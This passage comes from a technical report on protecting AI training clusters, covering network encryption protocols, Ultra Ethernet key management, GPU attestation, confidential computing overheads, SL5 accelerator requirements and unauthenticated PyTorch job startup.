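Distributing the keys is harder than running the cipher. A large job may use tens of thousands of network cards, any two of which may need to communicate, and a card at full speed can use up a key within minutes. Operators of Ethernet clusters can choose from four main protocols: MACsec, IPsec, Google's PSP and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet. None of them defines a format for native InfiniBand packets, so InfiniBand operators have to rely on partitions or encrypt data before it reaches the network card.

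### How a card protects one packet

All four protocols can use AES-GCM, which needs a secret key and a number that never repeats under that key, called a nonce ("number used once"). A packet goes through these steps:

1. The sending card adds one to its packet counter. It combines the counter with other information, such as a number that identifies the sender, to make the nonce.
2. Using AES and the key, the card turns the nonce into a stream of pseudo-random bytes as long as the data. It combines the stream with the data bit by bit, which encrypts the data.
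3. The card calculates a 16-byte tag from the key, the nonce, the encrypted data and any headers that need protection but have to stay readable.
4. The receiving card repeats the tag calculation. If its result differs from the tag in the packet, it discards the packet. Otherwise it regenerates the pseudo-random stream and recovers the data.

A switch can therefore read a protected header, but if anything changes the header, the tag no longer matches. Guessing a valid tag is impractical because there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible values. In ReDMArk's attacks on unencrypted RDMA, the attacker had only a 24-bit sequence number left to guess.

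The scheme fails if a card uses the same nonce twice with one key, because both packets are then encrypted with the same pseudo-random stream. An eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted packets to cancel out the stream and, if they know the contents of one packet, work out the other. Reusing a nonce also helps an attacker forge tags. A card that lost power and restarted its counter from zero could easily reuse nonces, so these protocols need rules to prevent it.

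### MACsec, IPsec and PSP

MACsec encrypts traffic on one Ethernet link at a time. The server's network card encrypts a packet with a key it shares with the first switch. The switch decrypts the packet, looks up where to send it, and encrypts it again with the next link's key. A packet that crosses three switches is therefore in clear text inside each one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, an article that promotes products from the chip designer Rambus, acknowledges that operators have to trust every device along the path.

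With link-by-link encryption, a card needs keys only for its own link, however large the training cluster is, and the switches can still sum gradients. MACsec also adds protection that 802.1X lacks after login, because a device inserted into the cable cannot send valid packets without the link's key. An operator who owns the switches and worries mainly about tapped cables may need nothing more.

With IPsec, the network cards at the two ends share the keys, and the switches forward packets whose contents they cannot read. Each pair of cards normally has a separate key for each direction. A cluster of 100,000 cards has about 5 billion pairs, and a card that communicates with all the others needs nearly 200,000 keys. At 32 bytes each, those keys alone take up 6.4 megabytes, whereas the ConnectX-6 that Wang and colleagues tested had about 2 megabytes of fast memory for details of its active connections.

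Most jobs need far fewer keys than this. In a ring all-reduce, each card communicates with only two neighbours. Even if every card in a 512-card job needs to reach every other, each has 511 peers. IPsec is therefore realistic for smaller jobs but becomes difficult for very large ones, especially those that train mixture-of-experts models.

Google designed PSP to reduce this storage and published it in 2022. Its main simplification, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0* (2025), is that the receiving card keeps a single primary key and derives the key for each connection from it. Each packet carries an identifier that lets the card recalculate the right key, so it doesn't have to store one for each sender. The sender still needs to obtain and store a key for every card it sends to, which takes up 3.2 megabytes in the 100,000-card example.

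IPsec may eventually derive keys in a similar way. The IETF draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (July 2026) proposes this because storing a separate key for each flow can strain a device's memory.

### Ultra Ethernet's secure domains

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium set out to remove the sender's storage problem as well. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) lists MACsec, IPsec and PSP among the design's models, along with ReDMArk and sRDMA, a 2020 prototype that added encryption and authentication to RDMA and ran the cryptography on programmable network cards. Hoefler also co-wrote the sRDMA paper and the ReDMArk paper, which showed how to attack RDMA, and he helped to design Ultra Ethernet, a possible successor to RDMA.

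Ultra Ethernet's central idea is the secure domain, a group of network cards that share one secret, the domain key. Even a domain of 100,000 cards needs only one such key. A management program creates the domain, controls which cards may join, gives each card an identifier and distributes the key. This program can be part of the software that launches jobs, which makes it practical to give each job its own domain.

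Cards can use the domain key in three ways:

- In direct mode, every card encrypts with the domain key itself. All cards that implement the security layer have to support this mode.
- In cluster mode, each card encrypts with its own source key, which it derives from the domain key.
- In client-server mode, a server derives a different key for each client, and each client receives only its own key.

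Cluster mode is the most suitable for a large training job. It calculates the source key as follows, where ‖ means joining values end to end:

source key = KDF(domain key, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey value ‖ source identifier)

KDF, a key derivation function, always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can recover the domain key from that output. "U1" is a fixed label for cluster mode. The epoch is a 16-bit number that the management program controls, and the rekey value comes from the packet counter. The source identifier is either a number assigned to the card or the card's IP address.

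All the inputs except the domain key and the label are in the packet or can be derived from its fields. The receiving card can therefore calculate the sender's key when the packet arrives, and neither card has to store a key for the other.

The card then encrypts the packet using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. On IPv4, the nonce consists of the 32-bit source identifier, the 16-bit epoch and a 48-bit packet counter. The card combines the nonce with a secret mask before using it, so an eavesdropper does not know the exact value that enters the cipher. The security header and 16-byte tag add 28 or 32 bytes to a packet, which is less than 1% of 4,096 bytes.

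In the most protective configuration, an eavesdropper can still read the ordinary network headers, the domain and source identifiers, the epoch and the counter. The sequence numbers, memory addresses and data are encrypted. This prevents attackers from copying access tokens out of packets, which they can do with unencrypted RDMA.

Ultra Ethernet cards must support protected and unprotected services at the same time, so encryption alone does not stop an attacker from sending an unencrypted packet to a protected job. The card marks such a packet as unauthenticated, and a separate check determines whether the destination service accepts traffic from the source's security domain. A fault in this check could undermine the protection even if the encryption worked perfectly.

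Switches also need to report congestion, which they can do by marking a packet or by cutting off its data and forwarding only the headers. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's specification doesn't authenticate these signals, so part of the traffic is unprotected. A shortened packet cannot open a connection or change data in memory, but an attacker who controls a switch could use false congestion signals to slow a job down. Taranov and colleagues showed how severe such slowdowns can be on RoCE.

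The design has changed little since its first release. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists version 1.0.3, published on 16 July 2026, as the current one. Its *Ultra Ethernet Specification 1.0.3 Release Notes* (2026) record one change to the security section, which clarifies how cards create the mask in direct mode. According to the consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026), the previous revision corrected the pseudocode for constructing the 256-bit key so that it matched the reference software. The correction matters because two cards that construct the key differently will reject each other's packets.

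### How long one key lasts

AES-GCM gives less protection as a key encrypts more packets. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2<sup>27</sup> and 2<sup>34.5</sup> packets, depending on whether the security analysis considers one user or many. At 800 Gb/s, a card sends 24.4 million packets of 4,096 bytes each second. Its key would therefore last:

- 2<sup>27</sup> ÷ 24.4 million = 5.5 seconds at the lower limit
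- 2<sup>34.5</sup> ÷ 24.4 million = 996 seconds, or 16.6 minutes, at the upper limit

In direct mode, all the cards use the same key. If 10,000 of them send at full speed, together they reach the upper limit in about 0.1 seconds and the lower limit in about half a millisecond. No management program could replace keys on 10,000 cards that quickly.

The specification does not require it to, because each card counts only the packets it sends. A card in this example would continue for up to 16.6 minutes before its own counter reached the limit. But the security of AES-GCM depends on how much data all the cards together encrypt with a key. Direct mode therefore seems suitable only for small domains or light traffic, unless the operator divides the limit by the number of cards.

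Cluster mode avoids the problem because each card has its own source key, with its own limit. Cards can also renew their source keys automatically, using the rekey value in the formula. This value consists of selected bits of the packet counter. In the consortium's example, it changes every 2<sup>32</sup> packets, or about every three minutes at 24.4 million packets a second. The sender and receiver both calculate the new key from the packet's counter, without exchanging messages. An operator who prefers the lower limit can select different bits so that the key changes every few seconds.

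With automatic renewal, the domain key can last much longer. At this rate, the 48-bit counter would run out after 133 days, although an operator may want to replace the domain key sooner in case it leaks.

The consortium recommends cluster mode and automatic renewal but does not require them. A buyer planning a large cluster should therefore check that a card supports both features as well as encryption.

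### Replacing keys and rejecting old packets

Each card has two slots for a domain key, so a job can continue while the key changes:

1. The management program tells every card to change keys. Each card puts the new key in its unused slot.
2. The cards start sending with the new key but continue to accept both. One bit in each packet shows which key the sender used.
3. After a transition period, the cards stop accepting the old key.

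If one card gets the new key late, it will discard packets from cards that have already switched to that key. Those cards must send the packets again, and the whole job may have to wait. The management program should therefore deliver the new key to every card before any of them starts using it.

An operator also removes a compromised server by replacing keys. The management program can give a new key to every card except that server's, or move the other cards to a new domain. Either way, removing one server from a 10,000-card domain means updating all the other servers' cards.

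Changing the epoch is a smaller step that keeps the same domain key and is mainly for cards that restart. A card that has lost its packet counter has to obtain a new epoch before it sends anything, so that its nonces differ from those it used before. The protection also depends on the management program never giving two cards in a domain the same source identifier. In cluster mode, two such cards would derive the same key and could use the same nonces.

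A valid tag does not show that a packet is new. An attacker could record an encrypted packet and send it again later, for example to overwrite current gradients with old ones. On an open connection, the receiving card uses the packet's sequence number to detect the repetition. It is harder to detect a replayed packet that reopens a connection that has already closed. The consortium allows two solutions:

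- The receiving card chooses a random starting number for the new connection. This adds a delay because the sender has to wait for the number.
- The cards remember a minimum starting number and raise it when a connection closes. The receiver rejects any attempt to open a connection with a lower number. This usually avoids the delay.

Sequence numbers eventually start again from zero, and an old packet could then look current. To prevent this, cards have to close and reopen an encrypted connection after about two billion packets. A single connection running at 24.4 million packets a second would reach that limit in 88 seconds, so an operator should measure whether reopening connections causes pauses.

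Some of Ultra Ethernet's delivery modes lack this protection, including one for operations that a card can safely repeat, such as writing the same data to the same place twice. The receiver does not check for duplicates in this mode, so an attacker could replay an old write after newer data had replaced it. Cards built for the consortium's two AI profiles do not have to support the mode, and operators can turn it off.

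To defend against guessed tags, a card that receives too many packets with wrong tags has to discard all traffic in the domain and alert the management program. An attacker who can insert packets could presumably trigger this deliberately and stop the job. A high threshold makes this harder but gives the attacker more guesses, though the extra guesses should matter little with a 16-byte tag.

### What a shared key leaves unverified

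The domain key is the only secret in the formula for a source key, so anyone who has it can calculate every other member's source key, decrypt that member's packets and forge new ones with valid tags. A valid tag shows that the packet came from someone with the domain key, but not which member sent it.

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium requires network cards to keep keys in a protected area that ordinary programs cannot read, so an intruder who takes over a server does not necessarily get the domain key. An intruder who controls only a training program can make the card encrypt false data, but the packets still carry the server's own identifier.

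An intruder with administrator rights is a greater danger. The consortium's security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the card's driver, the part of the operating system that controls the card. The driver helps assign the job and security settings that go into each packet, and an administrator can usually replace it. If a card lets its driver choose the source identifier or address, an intruder might be able to send packets in another server's name without learning the domain key. Having a DPU or locked firmware control these settings would reduce the risk.

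An intruder who controls one server can already damage a model by sending false gradients in that server's name. Impersonating other servers could also let the intruder replace their contributions, and would make the source of the damage harder to trace. An intruder who extracted the domain key and tapped a switch could read traffic between other members of the domain.

The size of the domain therefore determines how much traffic a stolen key can expose. If a cluster of 100,000 cards uses a single domain, one stolen key exposes all their traffic, but if each 512-card job has its own domain, the key exposes only that job's traffic. The consortium allows several jobs to share a domain if they do not need isolation from each other, but jobs that belong to different tenants should not share one.

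Separate keys for each pair of cards avoid this weakness. With IPsec or PSP, if an intruder takes over server A, they get no key that would let them send packets to B in C's name. Client-server mode offers similar protection for storage, because each client has only its own key and cannot read or forge another client's traffic. This mode does not suit gradient exchange, where every card acts as both client and server.

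| Protocol | Who holds the keys | What a tap can read | Whom a compromised server could impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The devices at each end of a cable, including switches | Ethernet addresses on a cable, but everything inside a switch | Other servers, unless a switch checks source addresses |
| IPsec | The two communicating cards | Internet addresses, a key identifier and a counter | Nobody else |
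| PSP | The receiver has a primary key, and each sender has a key derived from it | Internet addresses, a key identifier and a counter | Nobody else |
| Ultra Ethernet, cluster mode | Every card in the domain | Network headers, domain and source identifiers, epoch and counter | Possibly any member of the domain |

All four protocols protect against a tap on a cable. Only the last three protect against a tap inside a switch or an administrator who copies traffic from the switch. Those three also provide a second barrier between tenants. If a partition fails and one tenant's packets reach another tenant's server, the receiving card discards them because the sender lacks the right key. None of the protocols stops an administrator who controls the key system and can issue a key to any machine.

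The consortium calls its design a "zero trust" architecture because it does not trust the switches. NIST uses the term more broadly. The specification leaves others to decide how to authenticate each card, check its firmware and deliver its keys, although these steps determine what can join a domain. If the management program gave the domain key to any server connected to an approved port, the packets would be strongly encrypted, but admission would still depend on implicit trust.

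### What products and cloud providers encrypt

IPsec is the most established option for encrypting RDMA between servers. NVIDIA's cards have been able to encrypt RoCE traffic in hardware since at least BlueField-2, which Diamond tested in 2022.

Products for Ultra Ethernet have appeared more recently. Lockwood notes in *Ultra Ethernet* that AMD describes its Pollara 400 card as "Ultra Ethernet ready". A card with this label may not support Ultra Ethernet's encryption, because encryption is optional in all three of the standard's profiles. For the same reason, heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* is wrong to report that every connection is encrypted as standard.

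Optional encryption also complicates mixed clusters. Two cards with the same profile must be able to communicate using the features they share. If one cannot encrypt, the operator must either accept unprotected traffic to and from that card or exclude it from the job.

Chip makers can buy ready-made circuit designs instead of developing their own. Rambus sells designs for MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet's security layer, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The article's recommendation to use all three in different parts of a network is reasonable, though it comes from Rambus, which has a commercial interest in it.

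At the NetDevConf networking conference in 2026, Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, demonstrated encrypted RDMA between two servers with Octeon DPUs. The system worked as follows:

1. A program on the server used the standard RDMA commands. A driver passed them to the DPU.
2. The DPU copied the data from the server's memory into its own.
3. Software on the DPU built the RoCE packets.
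4. A MACsec circuit encrypted the packets as they left the DPU, and the DPU on the other server reversed the process.

The presentation describes the encryption as "line-rate" but gives no measurements. Although the MACsec circuit may well keep up with the link, the system also makes an extra copy of the data and builds each packet in software. RDMA hardware exists largely to avoid both steps, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the method could carry training traffic at full speed.

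Its scheduling method is more useful. It relies on Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning work to servers. A program on each server reports whether the server's network devices support both RDMA and MACsec, and Kubernetes places jobs that request both features only on servers that offer them. An operator could use the same approach with other protocols to prevent jobs from starting on servers that cannot encrypt. However, Kubernetes accepts each server's own report, so a compromised server could falsely claim to support these features.

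Customers cannot easily tell from a cloud provider's general statements whether it encrypts training traffic. Google encrypts traffic between the host machines of its cloud customers, but it treats the special links between accelerators in its AI supercomputers separately. AWS uses its Nitro cards to encrypt traffic between many types of server. Microsoft uses MACsec on links between its data centres, which does not protect traffic between servers in the same data centre. Customers should therefore ask specifically about the scale-out network, including whether encryption covers traffic that bypasses the operating system and whether switches can read that traffic.

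It is also unclear whether some newer transport protocols encrypt traffic. Microsoft developed Multi-Path Reliable Connected (MRC) with NVIDIA and OpenAI, and Lockwood considers it very similar to Ultra Ethernet. Microsoft highlights MRC's ability to spread packets over several paths, shorten packets during congestion and monitor the network closely. It does not highlight encryption, although this does not prove that MRC lacks it.

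An operator may be able to add encryption to a transport that has none built in. If MRC uses ordinary internet packets, as RoCE does, IPsec or PSP could protect it, but the cards would again have to store a key for each destination.

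## Checking accelerators and encrypting the links between them

Encryption in the network card protects gradients only while they travel from one card to another. Before that, they are unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and as they cross PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other devices. The receiving card decrypts them before they cross PCIe again. An administrator of either server can usually read them at these points, as can someone who attaches a PCIe analyser, a common tool for debugging new hardware. Traffic on the scale-up network never reaches a network card, so MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's encryption do not protect it.

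When a server joins a job, a key service that checks only the server's certificate cannot detect whether someone has replaced the firmware on its accelerators. Attestation closes much of this gap because each device provides a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. Confidential computing hides data and code inside the server from the machine's own operator and operating system.

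### From a factory-installed key to the job's keys

NVIDIA publishes only part of its design, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of it by intercepting communication between the driver and an H100 GPU. As Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe it, attestation works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU and signs a certificate for it. Software cannot read the key.
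2. When the GPU starts, each stage of its firmware checks the signature on the next. The GPU also measures the firmware, which means it computes a short value that changes if anyone alters the code. It combines its secret with these measurements to create an attestation key.
3. A verifier, which can run on the tenant's server, collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
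4. The GPU sends a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. A single mismatch means failure.

If the report passes, a key service can release the job's secrets. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives the example of the key that decrypts a model. The service could release the domain key of an Ultra Ethernet job on the same condition, so a server with altered GPU firmware would never get it. For a job with 512 accelerators, the service would need 512 of these reports, plus reports from the servers' processors and preferably their network cards.

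Like the login at a switch port, attestation usually happens only once, so it does not detect a later intrusion. Attestation also accepts a known firmware version that has an undiscovered flaw. The operator also has to trust NVIDIA for the factory keys, the reference values and the list of revoked certificates, though it can see which firmware version it is trusting.

### The staging buffer between processor and GPU

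Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs starts with the server's main processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each create a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host operating system never has. The tenant's training program and the GPU driver run inside this virtual machine.

The GPU then blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. About 8% of the reads returned a value without protection, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

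Data in the GPU's memory stays unencrypted because the GPU has to compute with it. Its protection comes from access rules and the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip package.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory either, so on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the two exchange data through a staging buffer (NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer):

1. The driver encrypts the data inside the virtual machine, using AES-GCM and a key it has agreed with the GPU.
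2. It copies the encrypted data into ordinary shared memory, which the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the data, checks the tag, decrypts it and writes it into protected memory.

Data going the other way passes through the same steps in reverse, and message counters block replays.

With the staging buffer, the processor has to do the encryption, which is slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB/s for large transfers to a B200, a GPU from the generation after Hopper. Each GPU's encrypted session runs on a single processor core, so extra threads did not help. With 16 threads, transfers to the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s.

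Training on several servers faces a more serious problem. Asad and Grunseid report that turning on GPU confidential computing blocks network cards from reading or writing GPU memory directly. Gradients have to go from the GPU to its server's processor, then to the other server's processor, then to the other GPU. At 10 GB/s, the 56 GB that each GPU sent in the training step described at the beginning would take at least 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds over an unprotected 1.6 Tb/s path. The network card is also outside the protected area, so the virtual machine has to encrypt the gradients in software before sending them to the card.

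### Direct encrypted transfers over PCIe

Two standards can remove the staging buffer. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine check a PCIe device and admit it to the protected area. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic in hardware. Once admitted, a GPU can read and write the virtual machine's memory directly.

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the processor and the GPU must both support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass IDE traffic through. Blackwell GPUs can use the standards with suitable processors, firmware and drivers. But in June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

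In a training cluster, the network card needs TDISP as much as the GPU does. With both devices in the protected area, gradients could go straight from the GPU to the card over encrypted PCIe, and the card could re-encrypt them for the network. The data would briefly be unencrypted inside the card, so the verifier should check the card's firmware too.

### NVLink encryption from eight GPUs to a rack

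On Hopper, NVIDIA offered a choice between full protection for one GPU and partial protection for eight. The eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the processor, but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, which NVIDIA left unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation in this mode does cover the server's four NVLink switches as well as its GPUs.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but customers got this feature later than the chips. In an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink disappeared when they turned on confidential computing with eight GPUs. They were told that a later release would support this, and they eventually got it working with driver version 590. Buyers should therefore check the driver's release notes as well as the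 chip's specifications.

In Vera Rubin, NVIDIA extends the protected area to a whole rack. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Among the protections, NVIDIA lists TDISP, IDE, and encryption on both the NVLink connections between GPUs and the separate version of NVLink that joins CPUs to GPUs. Attestation also covers network cards and the running workload, and can use stored reference data in a cluster with no outside connection. NVIDIA claims "near-native performance" for the rack.

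This would cover training on several servers, but only within one rack. A job with 512 GPUs needs eight racks, and traffic between racks leaves the NVLink domain. The operator would still have to encrypt the scale-out network and give its keys only to racks that pass attestation. Buyers should also ask whether Vera Rubin's switches can sum gradients with encryption on, because on Blackwell, confidential computing disables a related feature that lets NVLink switches copy data to several GPUs at once.

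Other companies' offers are harder to compare because "confidential" can refer to the processor alone. AMD's SEV-SNP provides the processor's part of the protection in an NVIDIA system, and AMD has its own design for admitting PCIe devices. Neither by itself encrypts the links between accelerators. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered confidential virtual machines protected by the processor, and that Microsoft had recently added some with protected NVIDIA GPUs. Even with protected GPUs, training across several servers uses a separate virtual machine on each, and software has to secure the traffic between them.

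### Why early estimates of the cost were so high

Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a complete copy of the model. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, encryption made a GPT-2 XL training step 81.8 times as long.

The cause was the number of separate encrypted transfers. To overlap communication with computation, PyTorch, a widely used training framework, collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. A ring all-reduce among *n* GPUs takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and in each step every GPU encrypts one piece of data and decrypts another. With *k* buckets, the number of cryptographic operations per GPU is therefore:

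4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

ResNet-50, a small image model, needs 5 all-reduces per training step, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL needs 142, or 1,704 operations.

Each operation also has a large fixed overhead. In the paper's tests, protecting a 430-megabyte bucket added only 1.6 times as much overhead as protecting a 44-megabyte one. Increasing the bucket size reduced the number of all-reduces to nine and cut the total encryption overhead by 90%. Even larger buckets increased the total again, because they removed only one more all-reduce while the overhead of each rose to 2.7 times the original. With the best setting, protected training of GPT-2 XL still took 1.6 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3 times as long on four.

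These figures are a poor guide to current hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits. They checked it against a real protected H100, and the results for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But that test used a single GPU, so it could not measure how fast dedicated NVLink encryption would be. They also trained GPT-2 XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left very little computation to overlap with the communication between GPUs.

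The slowdown also depends on how a job divides the model. When Lee and colleagues split GPT-2 XL between two GPUs instead of copying it to both, the slowdown was only 21%, because the GPUs exchanged data in fewer and smaller operations.

### Measured costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, tested eight B200 GPUs in one server with Intel processors. They ran each job with confidential computing on and off, using the same machine and disks. Turning it on lengthened a training step for a model with 41 billion parameters from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or by 13%. For a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, the step went from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, an increase of 11%.

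The slowdown was 24% when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They explain that lower precision shortens the computation but not the communication, so encryption affects a larger share of the step. Their figures do not fit this explanation well. Even without encryption, the 8-bit step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 16-bit step, which suggests the 8-bit setup was poorly tuned.

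In direct measurements of the links, encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11% to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. All-reduce throughput fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16% loss, although the paper reports 10%. Small writes from one GPU to another slowed the most, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 13% training slowdown to encrypted communication. At the measured all-reduce speeds, each exchange would take about 19% longer, so communication would have to take up around 70% of the step to explain that slowdown. Some of it may have other causes. For example, each instruction the processor sends to a protected GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test of text generation, sending 181 instructions separately made each step 2.4 times as long, but bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

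NVIDIA's own figures cover only inference, which means running a finished model. On its newer B300 GPUs, confidential computing lowered the throughput of a 397-billion-parameter model by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 configurations, with an average loss of 3.9%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, a level that only two of the configurations reached.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Effect of protection |
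|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, default buckets | 41.6 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, best buckets | 3 times as long |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 24% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | 11% longer |
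| NVIDIA | B300s | Inference, 397-billion-parameter model | 1.0% to 7.5% less throughput |

A 13% slowdown would turn a 60-day training run into one of 68 days. On a billion-dollar cluster, that is equivalent to losing almost $120 million of equipment. A tenant who doesn't trust its cloud provider may accept this, but a company that owns the building has less reason to. The slowdown could be much larger across several servers, because the B200 tests all ran inside one server and so avoided the blocked RDMA path.

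### What a hostile host can still do

Gu and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the paths between the virtual machine and a single H100. They found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands the driver sends to the GPU but leaves much of the information about them readable in shared memory. A hostile host could see which commands were in progress. It could also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write, which might let it repeat, reorder or drop commands.

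Another weakness is that the host could tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing its memory before reuse. The GPU checks a signature on the instruction to erase, but the completion signal is unprotected. The duration of some transfers also revealed their approximate size.

None of these findings demonstrates the theft of a model. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA and recommended protecting the remaining information and hiding the timing differences. They could not assess the most important path, which carries model weights and training data, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed. They also could not test NVLink encryption or TDISP, which were unavailable on their machine.

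The virtual machine is a more important target because it holds the unencrypted program and has full rights to configure the GPU. An intruder inside it can use the GPU as the tenant would. Confidential computing therefore helps against a malicious administrator or a tap on PCIe, but not against an attacker who breaks into the training software itself and sends false gradients. The host can also stop the job at any time, because NVIDIA's design does not aim to prevent denial of service.

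Physical attacks are a further weakness. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that devices placed on PCIe or memory connections should not be able to leak data, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". It is unclear where that exclusion begins, since researchers have published attacks on both Intel's and AMD's memory protection that use devices placed between the processor and its memory. Gu and colleagues also cite BadRAM, an attack on AMD's protection in which a tampered memory module misreports its size, so that two addresses lead to the same location.

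Such attacks need access to the server, which rules out most outsiders but not an insider or a technician at the factory. An attacker who extracted a processor's attestation key could sign reports for another server that has no protection, and the key service would send that server the job's secrets.

### What SL5 asks of accelerators and their links

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, sets the most demanding public requirements. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND for protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

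Under the draft, accelerators that handle the most sensitive models must encrypt everything they send each other over NVLink, its open alternative UALink or any similar link. The encryption must prevent both reading and alteration. Even with these links encrypted, the host could read data as it enters or leaves the accelerator, so data must arrive encrypted from its origin. The accelerator has to shut the host out of the relevant memory before decrypting the data, and encrypt any results before letting the host back in.

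Thiergart and colleagues criticise Blackwell because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the confidential virtual machine on the host's processor. They want the accelerator to isolate memory and check code itself, even if an attacker controls the entire host. Gu and colleagues' findings support this criticism, since the driver in the virtual machine holds the same session keys as the GPU. Vera Rubin's rack-wide domain also includes the processors, so it probably has the same dependence.

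| SL5 requirement | NVIDIA's current position |
|---|---|
| Encrypt all links between accelerators | Up to eight GPUs on Blackwell; 72 claimed for Vera Rubin |
| Let the accelerator itself shut out the host | Depends on the protected virtual machine |
| Keep keys where the host cannot reach them | True of the factory key, but the driver shares the session keys |
| Run only signed code, including each operation of a workload | Signed firmware; checks on other code depend on the virtual machine |
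| Resist tampering wherever data is in clear text | Sophisticated physical attacks excluded |

Signing code does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker might combine approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one permitted operation could copy weights into a buffer and another could send that buffer out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not rely on a trusted host processor. Or developers could merge many operations into a few large programs and verify that these programs cannot leak data. The second approach needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

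O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that encrypted links could also help an outside inspector confirm which accelerators are connected for a training run, or enforce a limit on how many can be connected. This would depend on strong tamper protection, because the chip's owner might be the one trying to defeat it.

An operator cannot add most of these features to chips it has already bought. The SL5 group wants AI companies to be able to reach its standard by 2028 or 2029, but lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist by then. Hardware security features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to press chip makers for them while the architecture is still being designed.

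## Job launchers, storage and management networks

The connections that start a training job, save its checkpoints and manage its servers carry far less data than the connections between accelerators. Most of them use ordinary network software, so established methods such as mutual TLS could protect them without special hardware. But many have no authentication because their designers assumed that only trusted machines could reach them. An intruder who can use one of these connections may not need to forge RDMA packets.

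### How a distributed job starts

A training program usually runs as one process per accelerator, so a job with 512 accelerators has 512 processes that must find each other before they can exchange gradients. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017) calls this stage "rendezvous". On NVIDIA hardware it goes roughly as follows:

1. The job launcher starts the processes. It gives each one a number, the total number of processes and the address of a coordinator, which is normally process 0.
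2. The coordinator listens at that address and runs a small shared store of names and values.
3. The other processes connect, write their own addresses into the store and read everyone else's.
4. All the processes wait until the last one has joined.
5. The processes start NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations. It uses ordinary TCP connections to set up the faster ones that will carry the gradients.

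PyTorch's distributed features have no authorisation, send messages unencrypted and "accept connections from anywhere", according to the *Security Policy* shipped with version 2.6. Anyone who can reach these features over the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job.

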